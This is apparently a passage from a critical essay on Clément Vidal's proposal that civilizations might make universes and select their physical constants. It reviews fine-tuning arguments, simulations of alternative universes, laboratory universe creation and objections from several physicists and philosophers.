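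Vidal borrows a calculation from Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni, who study how models respond to changes in their inputs, to show how little the usual method of changing one constant at a time explores. Suppose each of two constants can be low, actual or high. Their nine combinations form a three-by-three grid. Changing one constant at a time tests only the five combinations that form a cross and misses the four corners, where both constants change.

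If the constants vary continuously, the possible combinations fill a cube with n dimensions, one for each constant. The cross fits inside the largest ball that the cube can hold. The ball's share of the cube's volume is

π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ Γ(n/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

| Number of constants (n) | Combinations reached, with three values each | Ball's share of the cube |
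|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 9 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 7 of 27 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 25 of 531,441 | 0.00033 |
| 31 | 63 of about 6 × 10¹⁴ | 4.56 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Vidal gives the correct ratio for 31 constants, but his paper also prints it as two different percentages, both too small. The correct percentage is 4.56 × 10⁻¹³ %. Even this overstates how much of the space the usual method covers, because that method tests only the lines of the cross and not the rest of the ball.

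The calculation assumes that every constant has an upper and a lower bound, which Vidal admits is "not at all warranted" in physics. The ratio is the same wherever those bounds lie, and would be the same for a traffic model with 31 inputs. It therefore shows how many combinations remain untested, but provides no evidence about what they would produce. Similarly, if a lock with 31 dials is open and turning any single dial locks it again, it might have only one working combination or it might have millions.

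The physicist Rick Bradford distinguishes the claim that small changes in the constants would prevent complexity from the claim that the constants nevertheless fall within the narrow range that allows it. He argues that any complex universe should be sensitive to such changes, because complexity develops through a long series of local reductions in entropy, each of which restricts the constants. If he is right, this sensitivity does not distinguish our universe from other complex universes.

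### What happens when several constants change?

The physicist Victor Stenger made an early attempt to test by simulation how special our universe is. He called his program MonkeyGod, to suggest that a monkey playing with the constants could do as well as God. For each of 100 universes, the program randomly chose the strengths of electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force and the masses of the electron and the proton. Each value could be anywhere from 100,000 times smaller than ours to 100,000 times larger. Most of the universes had stars that lived long enough to make heavy elements.

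Vidal accepts that the simulation may be too simple. It leaves out most of the constants, and long-lived stars are only one requirement for life like ours. A sample of 100 is also much better for detecting common outcomes than rare ones. If half the sample has long-lived stars, the true share is probably between 40% and 60%, however many constants vary. But if none of the 100 had life, the true share could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take about 3 billion simulated universes, all without life.

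Fred Adams, an astrophysicist at the University of Michigan, studied stars in more detail in *Stars In Other Universes* (2008). He varied the strengths of gravity and electromagnetism, along with a combined quantity that sets nuclear reaction rates. Using a simplified model of a star, mostly solvable with pen and paper, he calculated which combinations allow a stable, long-lived object powered by fusion. With our universe's constants, the model gives the sizes, temperatures and brightnesses of real stars to within a factor of about two. Roughly a quarter of the combinations he considered allow stars.

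One reason is that stars can adjust to different constants. Adams shows that their typical mass is proportional to

M₀ = α_G^(−3/2) m_p,

where m_p is the proton's mass and α_G, about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, is a dimensionless measure of gravity's strength. In our universe M₀ is about 1.85 solar masses. If gravity were 100 times stronger and the proton's mass stayed the same, M₀ would be 1,000 times smaller, and stars could still exist at the lower mass. Davies's estimate that a change of one part in 10⁴⁰ would be disastrous concerned stars like the Sun, which is a much narrower target than stars of any kind.

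Adams's later work also considers planets. According to *Constraints on Alternate Universes* (2015), electromagnetism suppresses nuclear reactions if it is too strong and leaves no stable configuration for a star if it is too weak. The region between these limits is still "relatively large", though that judgement, like the earlier figure of a quarter, depends on the range of values considered.

Roni Harnik, Graham Kribs and Gilad Perez made a more drastic change in 2006 by removing the weak nuclear force. In our universe this force lets neutrons turn into protons, and the first step in the Sun's main chain of fusion reactions depends on it. They adjusted other constants to compensate. Their "weakless" universe forms galaxies and stars, and the stars make elements up to iron and slightly beyond. Some of these stars explode or merge, which spreads the elements through space.

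This is strong evidence that compensation can work, because a calculation that removed the weak force and changed nothing else would not have found this universe. But Harnik and his colleagues designed it to resemble ours, so it does not show how often a random set of laws would do as well. They also did not show that life could begin there.

Other studies have found more room for variation. In 2001 Anthony Aguirre described universes with a cold big bang, in which some cosmological quantities differ from ours by orders of magnitude without obviously ruling out intelligent life. Robert Jaffe, Alejandro Jenkins and Itamar Kimchi varied the masses of quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, and found sizeable ranges of masses that permit organic chemistry. None of these results extends to the origin of life, where the uncertainty is greatest.

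### Barnes against Stenger

The astrophysicist Luke Barnes criticized Stenger's 2011 book, *The Fallacy of Fine-Tuning*, in a long 2012 review of fine-tuning. Barnes concluded that only a very small subset of possible laws, constants and initial conditions permits intelligent life. He conceded that nobody can examine every possible universe, but argued that if life-permitting universes are rare among those physicists have explored, they are unlikely to be common just beyond that range.

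Stenger replied that he had never denied that slight changes would have prevented life as we know it on Earth. He claimed that other constants could compensate, or that another form of life could arise. The two positions are therefore closer than the title of his book suggests. Long-lived stars could be common even if intelligent life is extremely rare.

In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal says Barnes may well be right, but calls fine-tuning for life a conjecture because researchers have explored so little of the space of possible universes. This seems fair, since Barnes's extrapolation would be safe if the explored universes were a random sample, but physicists have mostly studied ones similar to ours.

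Vidal's standard of proof is less satisfactory. Its logical form requires that after a change in one constant, no adjustment of the others can restore the outcome. A single counterexample would then disprove fine-tuning, even if only one universe in a trillion produced the outcome. The probabilistic form requires that no such adjustment can make the outcome more likely than it is in our universe. But a universe can be very unusual without being the best possible one, as Vidal recognizes elsewhere in the book. The share of universes that produce the outcome would be a more useful standard, once researchers had agreed on a measure.

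### How much of a universe can a computer simulate?

Vidal's main example of an ambitious simulation of our own universe is the Millennium project, which published its first results in 2005. Its simulations follow the formation and clustering of galaxies and quasars (extremely bright galactic centres) under the standard model of cosmology. The researchers did not repeat the full simulation many times, but its volume was large enough for useful statistics because distant regions serve as partly independent trials. Since all the regions have the same constants, comparing them provides evidence about robustness but not fine-tuning.

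Such work mainly concerns the first factor in the Cosmic Evolution Equation, the number of galaxies, and stops well before biology. A large galaxy is about 10²¹ metres across and a bacterium about 10⁻⁶, so a program that followed both in full detail would have to span 27 orders of magnitude. Vidal therefore proposes to divide the problem into smaller steps and connect them later. More computing power would help with some of these steps, but simulating the origin of life also requires a theory of how it happens. Until there is one, the results of any simulation that includes f_l will largely reflect its programmers' assumptions.

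Vidal's case for simulation draws on a conjecture by Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and computer scientist, that most complex systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. The conjecture is a good reason to run a model instead of looking for a formula, but it also casts doubt on simplified models, the only kind that Vidal considers useful. A simplified model may still get the statistics right, just as climate scientists can estimate average rainfall without predicting each storm, but nobody knows whether the origin of life is predictable in that way.

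Simulations could be useful sooner for testing Smolin's theory. Vidal suggests using them to look for universes with more black holes than ours, though only universes with constants close to ours would count against the theory. These simulations would need to follow only gas, stars and black holes, not life.

### If complex universes are common

Vidal accepts that if simulations showed that universes as complex as ours are common, fine-tuning would need no further explanation. Cosmological artificial selection would then have little fine-tuning left to explain. One could still ask the separate question of why so many possible universes are fertile, but positing a civilization that selects constants would not answer it.

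If complex universes turned out to be common, the practical proposal would still apply, because heat death would still threaten life, but a civilization would have less need to select. If a quarter of all combinations of constants allowed stars, ten random choices would have a 94% chance of including at least one that did. If complex universes turned out to be rare, there would be more to explain, but a multiverse or Smolin's theory might explain it instead of artificial selection. The civilization's search would also be harder. If only one combination in 10¹⁵ worked, a random search would take about 10¹⁵ simulations on average. Vidal's method of varying the better results and trying again would be faster only if universes that nearly work tend to have constants close to those of universes that do.

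## Could a civilization make a universe, and would that explain ours?

To breed universes, a civilization would have to produce new ones and also influence their physical constants. Vidal expects this "hard" artificial cosmogenesis to be orders of magnitude more difficult than simulating a universe, but not impossible. Physicists have studied how a universe might be produced since the 1980s and have a partial theory, but they know almost nothing about how to influence its constants.

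### A universe from ten kilograms

Proposals for a laboratory universe rely on inflation, which a "false vacuum" could drive. A false vacuum is a state of empty space that has more energy than the lowest possible state but can persist for a time, as a ball can rest in a hollow partway down a hill. Its energy density stays the same as it expands, so a tiny patch could grow into a universe without taking more energy from the laboratory.

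*From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) quotes a 1990 estimate of the patch's size by Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven. At an energy of 10¹⁴ GeV (billion electronvolts), where many physicists expect the forces other than gravity to merge, the patch would have a radius of about 10⁻²⁴ centimetres and a mass of about 10 kilograms. That mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁷ joules, roughly what the world uses in half a day. Concentrating that energy is the hard part, because on these figures the patch would be about 10⁶¹ times as dense as an atomic nucleus. Collisions in the Large Hadron Collider reach about one seven-billionth of 10¹⁴ GeV. Ansoldi and colleagues note that planned accelerators might reach the necessary energy if gravity is much stronger at very short distances, as some versions of string theory predict.

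The new universe would create its own space as it expanded, on the far side of a wormhole, a tunnel between two regions of space. It would not expand into the laboratory, because a false vacuum has a lower pressure than the space around it. From the laboratory, it would look like a tiny black hole. The wormhole would then close, and the new universe would lose contact with ours.

General relativity poses a worse problem than the required energy density. In *Child Universes in the Laboratory*, Ansoldi and Guendelman (2006) explain that without quantum effects, only patches above a critical mass can grow from a very small size into a universe. In the standard models, every such patch must start from a singularity, which nobody knows how to set up.

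Farhi, Guth and Guven looked for a way around this in 1990. A smaller patch could form without a singularity, but would normally collapse. Quantum tunnelling, in which a system crosses a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, might instead take the patch to a state that expands for ever. But they could not find an ordinary spacetime connecting the two states, so they had to use a "pseudo-manifold", in which some points are covered more than once, and let volumes change sign. Without an accepted quantum theory of gravity, nobody can say whether that is legitimate.

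Other proposals start with a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole. Two monopoles might merge and begin to inflate, or a collapsing membrane might cause a single monopole to inflate. Either method could avoid the singularity, but nobody has found a monopole.

Even a successful experiment might be hard to recognize. One suggestion is that a tiny black hole containing a universe would radiate at a different rate from an empty one. At best, the makers could learn from this difference that they had produced a universe, but not whether it had the constants they wanted.

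### Could the makers choose the constants?

Ansoldi and Guendelman mention this possibility only in a footnote. They suggest that different ways of making a universe might produce forces of different strengths, or even different forces, but they give no method. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* describes one way constants might vary. In string theory, they could depend on which of a huge number of vacuum states a region settles into. Makers who could steer a region towards a particular vacuum state could choose its constants, but only from the combinations the theory allows.

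Crane thought that makers could do much less. Vidal, commenting on Crane's proposal that civilizations will make black holes, asked which kind would be suitable for producing a universe: one the civilization had made, the remnant of a star, the giant black hole at the centre of a galaxy, or even the whole universe if it collapsed. Crane replied that black holes do not really have kinds. According to the "no-hair" theorem, a settled black hole has only a mass, a spin and an electric charge. If black holes produce universes at all, they do so automatically, whatever their size, and a civilization can change only how many there are.

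He also rejected the idea of making universes as a separate purpose, and noted that the civilization would have no access to the new ones. He was not sure they would exist, since relativists disagree about whether the extra regions in the equations are physically real.

Three numbers are too few to specify 31 free parameters, so Crane's reply rules out choosing constants by choosing a type of black hole. It does not rule out choosing the vacuum state of a patch, because the no-hair theorem describes a black hole from the outside, and in the laboratory proposals the important differences are inside.

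In his book, Vidal distinguishes six levels of universe making, which show how much depends on this point.

| Level | What the makers do | What sets the constants |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | There are no makers | Random variation |
| Accidental | Make black holes for energy | Random variation |
| Artificial black hole production | Make black holes in order to produce universes | Random variation |
| Cosmic breeder | Nudge the constants in a chosen direction | Partly the makers |
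| Cosmic engineer | Set the constants precisely | The makers |
| God player | Choose from all possible universes | The makers |

Vidal leaves open which level is right. Crane favors the accidental level, and his physics allows nothing above artificial black hole production. Civilizations at those levels can affect which universes become common by making more black holes, but they do not select among designs. Selection in Vidal's sense begins at the level of the cosmic breeder.

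The three highest levels conflict with Vidal's doubts about messages. The loss of causal connection rules out later contact, but the makers could still include a message as the universe forms, when they would also have to set its constants. Setting 31 constants to ten digits each would take about 1,000 bits, enough for 130 characters of text. If the makers can choose the constants that precisely, they can probably also send a short message, for instance in digits that don't affect life. The physicists Stephen Hsu and Anthony Zee have suggested that a universe's creator could leave a message for its inhabitants.

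### Greben: will better physics remove the problem?

A civilization that makes universes can help to explain our constants only if the constants need such an explanation. The physicist Jan Greben, in a commentary on Vidal's 2010 paper, doubted that they do. Many fine-tuning arguments concern the masses of nuclei, but these follow in principle from the standard model of particle physics. Greben expects the standard model's parameters, usually counted as 21, to follow from a deeper theory with fewer parameters. His cosmological theory relates the typical mass scale of particle physics to gravity and the energy of the vacuum. That scale alone would not answer most fine-tuning arguments, because they usually depend on ratios between masses. Greben acknowledges that the masses of individual particles still have to be derived.

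He also denies that the initial conditions were fine-tuned. In his theory, the universe began with zero entropy and no particles, so there was nothing to specify, and random quantum events later determined what it would contain. Vidal replied that randomness at small scales does not prevent prediction at larger ones. Astrophysicists, for example, can predict how a star will evolve. He added that the initial entropy remains an open question without a quantum theory of gravity.

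Vidal's main reply was that fine-tuning certainly exists in current physics. He considered it an open question whether a more fundamental theory will one day explain the parameters. To avoid confusion, he recommended saying that "our current physical models require fine-tuning" rather than that the universe is fine-tuned.

This is sensible, but it concedes a good deal to Greben. A gap in current models is a reason to look for better models, and physicists have filled such gaps before without invoking makers. If a deeper theory allowed only one set of constants, a civilization might still make universes and perhaps vary their initial conditions, as *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* points out, but it would have no constants to select.

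### Vaas's objections

Vaas accepts that the proposal is compatible with a scientific worldview, since the makers would be natural beings. His objections concern whether it works and what it explains.

One objection is that simulating a universe does not create one, just as simulating a river does not make anything wet. Even makers who uploaded their minds into a simulation would eventually perish with its hardware. Vidal agrees on both points. His proposal survives them, but it then depends entirely on the uncertain physics of producing real universes.

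A more serious objection is that the makers need an origin. They could have evolved only in a universe that already permitted life, so the constants of that universe need explaining too. Vaas allows that their universe might have been simpler than ours, but not much simpler if it produced beings capable of making universes. The cosmologist John Barrow had raised the same problem for Harrison's version.

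Vidal replied that "who created the creators?" is a metaphysical question, like why there is something instead of nothing, and that every explanation of fine-tuning eventually leads to such questions. One can also ask where a multiverse or a fundamental theory came from. But a multiverse does not have to begin with a universe suited to life, whereas Vidal's makers would have needed one to exist. His explanation of fine-tuning therefore assumes an earlier case of fine-tuning.

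Vaas also objected that the proposal explains our complex universe by something still more complex, a civilization able to make universes. John Byl had made this criticism in 1996, in response to Harrison. Vidal accepted the description but argued that the usual preference for simpler explanations does not apply to an "ultimate theory", which tries to cover everything.

He could have given a better answer, which is that archaeologists explain pots by potters, who are far more complex than pots, and nobody objects. But archaeologists have independent evidence that potters existed and know roughly what they wanted, and nobody has such evidence about makers of universes. Vaas suggests that they might have been curious, wanted entertainment or needed somewhere to escape to, or that our universe might be an accident of one of their experiments. Makers who intended to move in would probably have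 kept their own constants, because different ones might have killed them, while those who were merely curious might have tried almost anything. Unless we know something about their aims, we can use makers to explain any set of constants, which is Vidal's own objection to explaining the constants by God.

### What kind of speculation is it?

Vidal partly answers these criticisms by distinguishing three kinds of speculation. A speculation is scientific if we have strong reasons to expect that observations or experiments will one day support or refute it. It is philosophical if it extends scientific knowledge and philosophical principles to answer a fundamental philosophical question. Anything that goes further is fictional. He counts Smolin's theory as scientific, his own as philosophical, and the idea that we live in a simulation as fictional.

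These labels help clarify what a proposal is meant to do, but Vidal applies them inconsistently. His complaint that the simulation hypothesis makes no difference applies equally to the claim that somebody made our universe, unless that claim implies something about what we should observe. The claim that our descendants might make one is different, because physics could eventually show whether that is possible.

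### Three readings of the proposal

Vidal's reply to Vaas separates three versions of cosmological artificial selection, which make increasingly large claims.

In the most modest version, artificial selection happens only in the future. Our universe could have arisen by chance, from a fundamental theory, in a multiverse or through God, and intelligent life might later make others. This version avoids the question of who made the makers, but it doesn't explain why our universe's physical constants have the values they do.

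Vaas also argues that if we could make universes, ours would be unlikely to be the first whose inhabitants did so, since that would give us a suspiciously special place at the start of the chain. His argument works under some assumptions. Suppose that the inhabitants of each universe make two more, and that this continues for ten generations. Only one of the resulting 2,047 universes is the original, so a randomly chosen one almost certainly had makers. But if black holes also produce universes, as Smolin supposes, each universe might have 4 × 10¹⁹ natural offspring and only two artificial ones. If we made a universe, that would then be weak evidence that somebody had made ours.

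In the second version, artificial selection also happened in the past. This would explain our constants but not those of the makers' universe, and adding earlier makers only repeats the problem.

Vidal's third version has no first universe. Universes and civilizations have always produced each other in an endless cycle, and the tuning never improves, which avoids the problem of simpler beginnings that Vidal had raised against Stewart. He cites the philosopher Claude Gratton, who argues that an infinite regress is not necessarily a fault. It seems like a fault only if we insist that a process without a beginning must begin somewhere.

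Gratton's point shows that the cycle is not contradictory, but an explanation needs more than that. In 1697, Leibniz imagined a geometry book that had always existed, each copy made from an earlier one. We could explain every copy by the one before it, but not why there is a geometry book at all, or why it has those contents. Similarly, each civilization in Vidal's cycle could explain the constants of the next universe, but nothing would explain why the whole series has these constants rather than others that would also have allowed civilizations able to make universes.

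Selection could still affect how long a lineage lasts. If each civilization made only one universe, and each universe had a 99% chance of producing another universe-making civilization, a lineage would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 generations. A lineage has a chance of lasting forever only if each civilization makes, on average, more than one universe that produces such a civilization. Lineages with more reliable methods would outlast the others. But this would be selection for better universe making, and if methods or constants improved over time, the problem of a simpler beginning would return. Without improvement, selection cannot explain how the tuning arose.

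An endless cycle also needs an endless supply of usable energy. Vidal calls this problem "exquisitely difficult" and suggests that the extreme densities involved might erase the old universe's entropy, so that the new one would not inherit it. The laboratory proposals offer him some support, since a ten-kilogram patch could in theory grow into a whole universe, but they do not show that a civilization could keep doing this forever.

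### Looking for evidence

Gardner proposed four developments he thought would support the idea: the discovery of extraterrestrial intelligence, the evolution of sentience in animals other than primates, a conscious artificial organism, and intelligence beyond the human level. All four could also occur in a universe that nobody had made, and Vidal considers them too general to test the idea specifically.

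The evolutionary psychologist Michael Price made a more theoretical argument in 2017. Biologists recognize adaptations, such as eyes, partly by their improbable order. Price argued that if selection also acts on universes, the most improbably ordered thing in them is the most likely to be an adaptation. In his view that is intelligent life, not black holes as Smolin had suggested. However, ordinary evolution already explains the order of living things, and nobody knows whether universes reproduce and pass on their traits as animals do.

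In 2019, Vaas still treated artificial selection as one option alongside chance, a fundamental theory and other forms of selection. He argued that a selection process independent of observers must make some kinds of universe more common than others, for example through unequal rates of reproduction. Nobody can check this directly by counting universes.

The physicist Jeffrey Shainline proposed an indirect test in 2020. Observational selection can explain why we find constants that permit life, but not why they also permit advanced technology, since we could exist without it. If making black holes requires such technology, selection through civilizations should favour constants that permit it too. Shainline pointed to silicon electronics, superconductors and liquid-helium cooling as technologies that seem surprisingly well suited to the task. He proposed using computer models of materials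 to find which constants allow stars, life and these technologies together. If the overlap is very small, observational selection alone would not explain why our universe lies within it.

This is the most promising of the tests, because a multiverse with observers does not already lead us to expect what it would detect. We would still have to decide what counts as a small range. We might also choose technologies just because they happen to work here. Engineers in a universe without usable silicon might build computers from something else, so a fair test would have to consider every technology that could do the job, including those that nobody in our universe has had any reason to invent.
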